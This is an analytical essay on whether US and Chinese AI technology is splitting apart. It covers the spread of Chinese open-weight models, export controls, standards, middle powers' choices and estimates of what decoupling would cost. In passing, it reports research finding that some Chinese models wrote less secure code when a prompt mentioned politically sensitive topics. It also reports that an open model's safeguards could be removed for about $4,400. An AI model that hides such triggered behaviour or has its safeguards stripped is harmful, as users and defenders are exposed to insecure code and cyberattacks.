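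Like the Nairobi hospital, Airbnb could keep its assistant running even if all trade between the United States and China stopped tomorrow, and Alibaba doesn't receive the conversations. If the assistant's servers use Nvidia chips, as most American data centres do, Airbnb depends much more on its cloud company and Nvidia than on Alibaba, because it needs working chips every day.

Airbnb depends on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen. It can keep its present copy, but that copy will fall behind, and Alibaba could charge for the successor or keep it closed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Airbnb also inherits whatever Alibaba trained into the model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes research, cited by the committees, in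 which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

Companies can usually replace Chinese models easily. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families and told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, though replacing one that was built into a larger system could take up to six months.

For now, Chinese open-weight models join the two stacks more than they divide them. An American company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips gives Alibaba influence and Nvidia a sale. Chinese developers also use American models and data to train their own models. According to Bot Mutiny, US security agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had used distillation on an industrial scale, training their models on answers collected from American ones. Forbes reported that American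 data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year. This mixing would become harder if the best Chinese models ran well only on Huawei's chips, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fears.

### Ban Chinese models or build better American ones?

The chairmen of the two committees, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their conclusions on November 20, 2026. They called the spread of Chinese models a security risk and compared it with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

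DoorDash's answers count against the comparison, since replacing a model mostly means changing software. But a model is much harder to find than a radio on a tower. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model, so customers who wanted to avoid Chinese AI could not have known before then.

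The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A contractor could still use Qwen for its private customers, but keeping two versions of a product costs money, so some contractors would probably drop Qwen altogether. This would come close to failing the exclusivity test inside the United States.

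The committees also warned about hacking. They cited an assessment that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and an estimate that removing most of its safeguards cost $4,400. The danger is real, but it comes from publishing a capable model's weights, so an American open-weight model with the same abilities would pose it too. The chairmen's first recommendation was an American open-weight programme.

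That recommendation is close to what open-source advocates want. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, started the ATOM Project in 2025 to argue for American laboratories, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips, that would train leading open models. He argues that researchers and companies build on the best open model they can get, so the United States will lose them if that model is always Chinese. Nvidia and other technology companies made a similar argument in a 2026 statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia has an obvious interest, because more open models mean more customers running models on their own chips.

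*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects*, predicted that open models would gain most in repetitive automated tasks. Airbnb's call summaries are a good example. For such work, a company needs a model that is cheap and good enough, and a ban without an American substitute would mainly raise its costs.

Amazon released a possible substitute, Ergo, on December 1. It is now the best American open-weight model, but Raschka found it 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. That may be enough for a company such as DoorDash, which considers price as well as scores.

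### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also slow the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

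The exemption protects everything that users have already downloaded, which Beijing could not recall anyway. But a new model is not public until its developer releases it. Depending on how the final rules define the restricted technologies, the developer might first need a licence, which officials could refuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported.

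There is no sign yet of a slowdown. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot met that date, less than three weeks after the ministry published the draft. A stricter final version could push Chinese companies towards selling access instead of publishing weights. Airbnb would then have to send its requests to a Chinese company's service, which could refuse them, and Chinese models would lose most of what makes them safe to depend on.

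### Research and patents

Two 2026 studies of the research behind these models seem to contradict each other. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found the United States and China moving apart. They took about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote together or cited each other. Two countries that publish a great deal will share many papers in any case, so the study compared the real counts with 500 random networks for each year. In these, each country kept, on average, its actual number of partner countries and its total number of links. Each pair then received a score:

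*z* = (actual links − average links in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation across the random networks

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. A collaboration counted as significant if it scored above 2. The US-China score had been falling since 2000 for both joint papers and citations.

Other countries fell into three groups. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. These groups do not closely match the political ones, since India, Singapore and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica.

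Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found little sign of decoupling. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and identified about 877,000 granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 652,000 granted in China from 2010 to 2023. They then measured how readily each country's patents cite the other's. For Chinese patents the formula is:

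*p* = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available to cite) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available to cite)

A value of 1 would mean that Chinese patents cite an American patent as readily as a Chinese one. Since about 2005 the measure has risen both for Chinese patents citing American ones and for American patents citing Chinese ones. But the dependence is lopsided in AI, where Chinese patents rely on American ones more than they do in other fields, and American patents cite Chinese ones less.

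Both studies can be right because they measure US-Chinese research links against different baselines. If 1,000 joint papers would be expected by chance in one year and researchers write 900, the shortfall is 10 percent. If 10,000 would be expected twenty years later and they write 6,000, the shortfall is 40 percent, even though joint papers have risen more than sixfold. Gallo and colleagues measured that kind of shortfall, and their supplement shows that the actual numbers of joint papers and citations kept rising. Fang and colleagues compared foreign citations with domestic ones, a measure that can rise even if links with third countries are growing faster.

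Neither study provides much evidence about the effects of the American chip controls. The first covers AI papers only up to 2021, a year before the controls began. The second uses patents, and a patent granted in 2023 usually describes work done some years earlier.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Three of the decisions were export controls. The study counted "forks", the copies of a project that programmers make to work on separately. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American.

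This is evidence only about timing, and even the timing is uncertain because the researchers guessed each developer's country from the hour of the day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's timestamps are, the Chinese group includes activity from the European working day and the American morning. Other events also fell within the five-week windows. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, which alone could have caused a burst of copying. The researchers claim only an association, and they note that Chinese policy favoured open source before the chip controls. Moonshot's shortage of computing power is better evidence that the controls encourage openness, but Moonshot is only one company.

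### Standards

Separate technical standards could make the US and Chinese stacks hard to combine even if models and ideas kept crossing between them. At present the stacks share a good deal. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, he used a tool that sends requests in OpenAI's format, and Moonshot's service accepted them. Moonshot gains customers by making it easy to switch, so it supports the format without any treaty or committee requiring it.

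China Standards 2035, which has worried Western analysts for years, was a research project that China's standards agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began in 2018. The government never published a plan under that name. In October 2021 the Communist Party and the government instead issued a National Standardization Development Outline. It called for a larger Chinese role in international standards, but it also set a target of adopting at least 85 percent of international standards as Chinese standards by 2025. That target suggests China was not planning a closed system.

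Much of China's detailed guidance on AI security comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which drafts national standards, most of them voluntary, and issues technical documents. Under its 2024 requirements for generative AI services, companies had to screen their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. A company building on someone else's model had to choose one registered with the authorities. The registered models came from Chinese companies, so in practice foreign companies' models were kept out for lack of political approval, although they would have worked technically.

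The US and China both work in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main global standards organisations. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time. Each participating country has one vote. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and China adopted it as a national standard in 2024. But the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

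China's labelling standard for AI-generated content shows that a country can set its own rule without creating a separate technical system. Since September 2025, services in China have had to put a visible label on AI-generated images and add a hidden field to the file recording which company produced them. An American company selling an image generator there would have to add some code to do both, but it could keep the same chips and image format. A phone elsewhere would open the picture and ignore the hidden field. The file could also carry a signed record under C2PA, a rival labelling standard backed by Adobe and Microsoft, as long as the company wrote the Chinese field before signing.

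An incompatible standard would have cost foreign companies much more. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold in the country must use WAPI, its own security system for Wi-Fi, and disclosed the encryption method only to selected Chinese companies. To comply, a foreign laptop maker would have needed one of those companies as a partner and a different product for China, rather than just an added label. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after the United States objected.

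## Must other countries choose a side, and what would a full split cost?

Few countries have a market large enough to dictate terms to foreign suppliers, as China tried to do with WAPI. Most have to weigh the terms that the American and Chinese sides offer. So far Washington has made particular companies give up Chinese equipment in return for American chips, but has not made a whole country give up Chinese technology.

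### The Gulf

G42, a state-linked AI company in Abu Dhabi, had to choose a side. To complete a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in April 2024, it had to remove all Chinese equipment from its facilities, according to L'Orient Today's *Despite US demands, Abu Dhabi struggles to distance itself from Chinese tech*. Microsoft officials watched it dismantle the Huawei hardware. G42 also gave up its Chinese investments under American pressure, but ChinaTalk's *Silicon Oasis* reports that they went to Lunate, another company in the business empire of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed. The state telecoms company, e&, kept launching products with Huawei.

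In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for chip exports. It came to cover up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Some American officials thought Washington had got too little in return on China. In July 2026 the US government let the UAE's government and approved companies import AI chips without a licence, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). G42 will lose this exemption unless it becomes an American company by April 10, 2027, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues' *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

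Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found no visible concession by the UAE on its relationship with China. It also warned that abolishing the licences had removed their limits on Chinese companies' remote access. The November chip rule seems to have restored some of those limits. It controls how data centres use the chips, and Egan and colleagues pointed out that the July approval does not override such controls.

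Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, accepted clearer terms. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it had guaranteed American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Humain also agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers in order to get its chip licences. But it plans to offer customers Chinese open models, and it based its own Arabic model on MiniMax-M3, from a Chinese start-up.

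Plenty of other Chinese technology remains in the region. Huawei works with large telecoms operators in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, and Alibaba opened a new data centre in Dubai in 2025, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026). The UAE has publicly committed to the United States as its "primary" technology partner, according to Dent's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026), but that wording leaves room for a secondary partner.

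### What OpenAI and Microsoft say about the UAE

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in The Washington Post in July 2024 that the choice was between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". In May 2025 his company started OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments local data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT. In return, the governments help pay for the data centres and invest in OpenAI's American ones.

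The first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. G42 is leading construction of a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes stopping governments from using AI to amass control, but it is hard to see how the company could guarantee that in a country without competitive national elections. The campus gives OpenAI computing power, which G42 is funding, according to BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*.

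Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in a February 2025 blog post that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would push friendly countries such as the UAE, India and Poland towards China, because they could no longer count on American supply. Microsoft has a large interest in the outcome. It owns a stake in G42, whose board includes Smith, and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

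So far, the evidence on chips gives Smith's argument little support. The UAE waited about a year for the first chips under its 2025 agreement and did not switch to Huawei. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Huawei tried to arrange small exports of its Ascend chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts "fizzled" under the threat of an American backlash. Huawei also had few chips to spare. Smith's warning will be more convincing if Huawei's output grows, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argued that because of this prospect, the time for building American partnerships in the Gulf may be running out.

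### The European Union

The EU wants more control over its AI, but its plans are mostly for data centres. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed a network of "AI factories" around public supercomputers and up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. European organisations would run them under European law. Most of the chips will probably come from Nvidia, as they did for Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER, in Germany.

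European companies depend on American ones for cloud services too. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European market and local providers 15 percent. Europe has a serious model developer, France's Mistral, but Mistral (2026) said it had expanded its partnership with Microsoft to get more computing capacity in Europe. If Washington restricted that supply, the EU could keep its data and its models but would struggle to add computing power.

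In a joint trade statement with the US in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with American ones. The statement did not require the EU to remove Chinese equipment. But in January 2026 the European Commission, for its own reasons, proposed forcing telecoms companies to phase out "high-risk" suppliers, which most observers expect to include Huawei.

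### India

India also excluded much Chinese technology without the US requiring it. After a deadly border clash in 2020, it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it later kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion, rents chips, most of them made by Nvidia, to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition, at the summit. It still describes its foreign policy as strategic autonomy, meaning it works with rival powers without binding itself to either. Both the United States and China supported the summit's declaration, and India remains in BRICS, which includes China and Russia.

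India's technical choices are also mixed. In 2025 its IT minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Rhodium Group notes that India also signalled it would follow China in reserving the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band for mobile networks, while the United States gives the whole band to Wi-Fi. India seems willing to let Washington shape its choice of chips, but it decides on models and radio standards separately.

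### Malaysia and Kenya

Malaysia has used both American and Chinese technology in its infrastructure. The conglomerate YTL agreed with Nvidia in 2023 on a $4.3 billion AI project that includes a data centre in Johor, while the phone company U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE for the country's second 5G network. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips for a national AI system, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The US government had just warned that using those chips could break American law, which gave Malaysia good reason to avoid them even though it could keep Huawei's 5G equipment.

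The November 2026 rule makes the choice harder, because Malaysia's own data-centre companies now need a licence for American chips and could lose their Chinese customers. A local operator can apply and wait, sell its site to an American company, or try to buy from Huawei. The first two options look more realistic for now.

Singapore faced the same licence requirement despite being a founding member of Pax Silica. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, had built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on American models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen.

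Kenya has dealt with both sides. In 2019 it signed a contract worth about $170 million with Huawei for a data centre and related services at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment plan for Kenya, including a geothermal-powered data centre. Neither agreement publicly required Kenya to avoid the other side's technology. Kenya has since joined China's AI cooperation organisation and is not one of the five countries that the November rule singles out.

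A buyer with little money, such as the Nairobi hospital, has a financial reason to mix Chinese and American models. Rhodium Group reports that companies can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90 percent by sending simple work to cheap Chinese models and keeping expensive American ones for difficult tasks. Huawei's hardware is less attractive because it uses a lot of electricity, which is scarce in Kenya.

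The hospital may have to follow American terms even if it never deals with the US government. The UAE wants to become an AI "bridge" to Africa and other developing regions, according to Hussain's *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’*. If the UAE serves Kenyan customers from data centres full of Nvidia chips, the US conditions on those chips will apply to the service too.

### Leverage or dependence?

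Optimists think middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with some weight in AI, can use the rivalry to get better terms. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* argued that credible Chinese models give Gulf states bargaining power with American companies over prices and technology transfer. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, recommended four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML shows how valuable such specialisation can be, but it took decades to build.

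Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment are more pessimistic. In *The AI Divide* (2026), they consider countries that align with one power, play the two against each other, or try to build their own technology. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary, *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, aligning can bring access but reduce independence, while technological sovereignty would require substantial investment.

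Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, a daunting sum for middle powers. But Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could lead in adapting advanced AI to their own governments and economies. This is a more hopeful argument than that of *The AI Divide*, which Leicht had published with a different co-author three days earlier. A country can adapt AI well using technology it has bought, though it remains exposed if the seller withdraws it.

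In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Rhodium Group says the episode strengthened demands for national control over AI and made open-weight models more attractive.

The same report compares China with a "G7+" group across a broader stack than most studies cover, starting with raw materials. The group includes the United States, the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The report converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4 and averages them for each layer.

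| Layer | Stronger side | An indication of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by far | It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China | By 2030 it could power more than twice the data-centre capacity projected for the US |
| Chips | G7+, by far | TSMC's most advanced capacity is over 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at a less advanced level |
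| Cloud | G7+, by far | US companies outspent Chinese ones ten to one on data centres in 2025 |
| Models | About level | American models perform better, and users download Chinese ones more |
| Networks | G7+, slightly | Huawei and ZTE still have about half of 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 |
| Devices | China, by far | It made 47 percent of the world's smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications | G7+, by far | No Chinese seller of online business software earns over $1 billion a year |

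A country that joined an exclusive Chinese bloc today would struggle to get enough chips and cloud services. One that joined an exclusive American bloc would need other sources of magnets, batteries and cheap devices. Most governments therefore have a strong reason to avoid joining either. However, the index measures what each side can supply, and it treats the G7+ as a unit even though France and the United States may not act together.

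The index also suggests that countries have more bargaining power over models than over chips. Two roughly equal sellers compete in models, and customers can switch between them, so the UAE can use Qwen to bargain with OpenAI. It cannot use Huawei to bargain with Nvidia, because there is only one practical source of advanced AI chips in large numbers. This supports Winter-Levy and Leicht on chips, the most expensive layer, and the optimists on most of what a user does with AI.

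### What economists think a split would cost

No large group of countries has had to give up one side's technology, so economists use models to estimate the cost. The most detailed model is in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, a 2022 World Trade Organization (WTO) working paper by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers. They divided the world into a Western and an Eastern bloc according to how similar countries' foreign policies were. In their severe scenario, trade between the blocs in all goods and services, including technology, becomes so expensive that it almost stops. In a milder scenario, tariffs rise instead.

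In the model, companies learn from the products they import. A factory that buys a better foreign machine can copy some of its ideas, so losing access to the machine also slows later improvements. With this effect included, the severe scenario reduced incomes by as much as 12 percent in some regions by 2040, and the losses were much larger than without it. Poorer regions lost the most because they had more to learn from richer ones.

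Suppose that people in one of the worst-hit countries would earn an average of $5,000 a year in 2040 if trade continued. A 12 percent loss would leave them with $4,400 that year, which could still be more than they earn now. If the economy would otherwise grow by 4 percent a year, the split would set it back by a little more than three years.

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues, modelled barriers to trade in high-tech goods and services and the resulting loss of shared knowledge. The IMF has summarised the cost as about 5 percent of GDP for many countries. In January 2023 another IMF team, led by Shekhar Aiyar, reviewed the estimates and put the cost of trade fragmentation at between 0.2 percent and almost 7 percent of global output. With technological decoupling added, the loss could reach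 8 to 12 percent in some countries. The ranges are wide mainly because the studies make different assumptions about how much trade stops and how easily buyers can find substitutes.

These estimates rest on work that predates the boom in AI chips and chatbots, and none of them models an AI stack. Later studies give some idea of the gains at stake. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* estimated that AI could raise global GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040. If poor countries remained far behind in digital infrastructure, their incomes would rise by about 8 percent, against 14 percent in rich ones. If they closed half the gap and adopted AI more widely, they could gain about 15 percent. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, included access to technology among the factors that determine who benefits, and found that advanced economies could gain more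 than twice as much as low-income ones.

Neither study simulates a world with separate American and Chinese AI. But their results imply that a poor country could lose a good part of its gains from AI if a split cut off its access to chips or cloud services. It would lose less if it could still download good AI models from either side, but the older trade models can't represent free downloads.

The two-bloc models also leave out much of the behaviour of countries such as Malaysia. Gulf states often vote with China at the United Nations but buy American chips for their data centres, so foreign policy is a poor guide to which countries would stop trading which goods. Trade can also move through third countries, which would lower the cost of a split. But long-run estimates can miss the disruption while companies replace suppliers, and they do not include the damage from a war.

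The models also leave out security. Supporters of chip controls believe they make other countries safer, and a government could reasonably give up some income for that. But if the controls make conflict more likely, as some opponents argue, countries would lose both income and safety. Nobody has a credible estimate of either effect in percent of GDP. The existing figures are most useful for narrow decisions, because a ban on selling one type of chip costs far less than stopping trade between two halves of the world.
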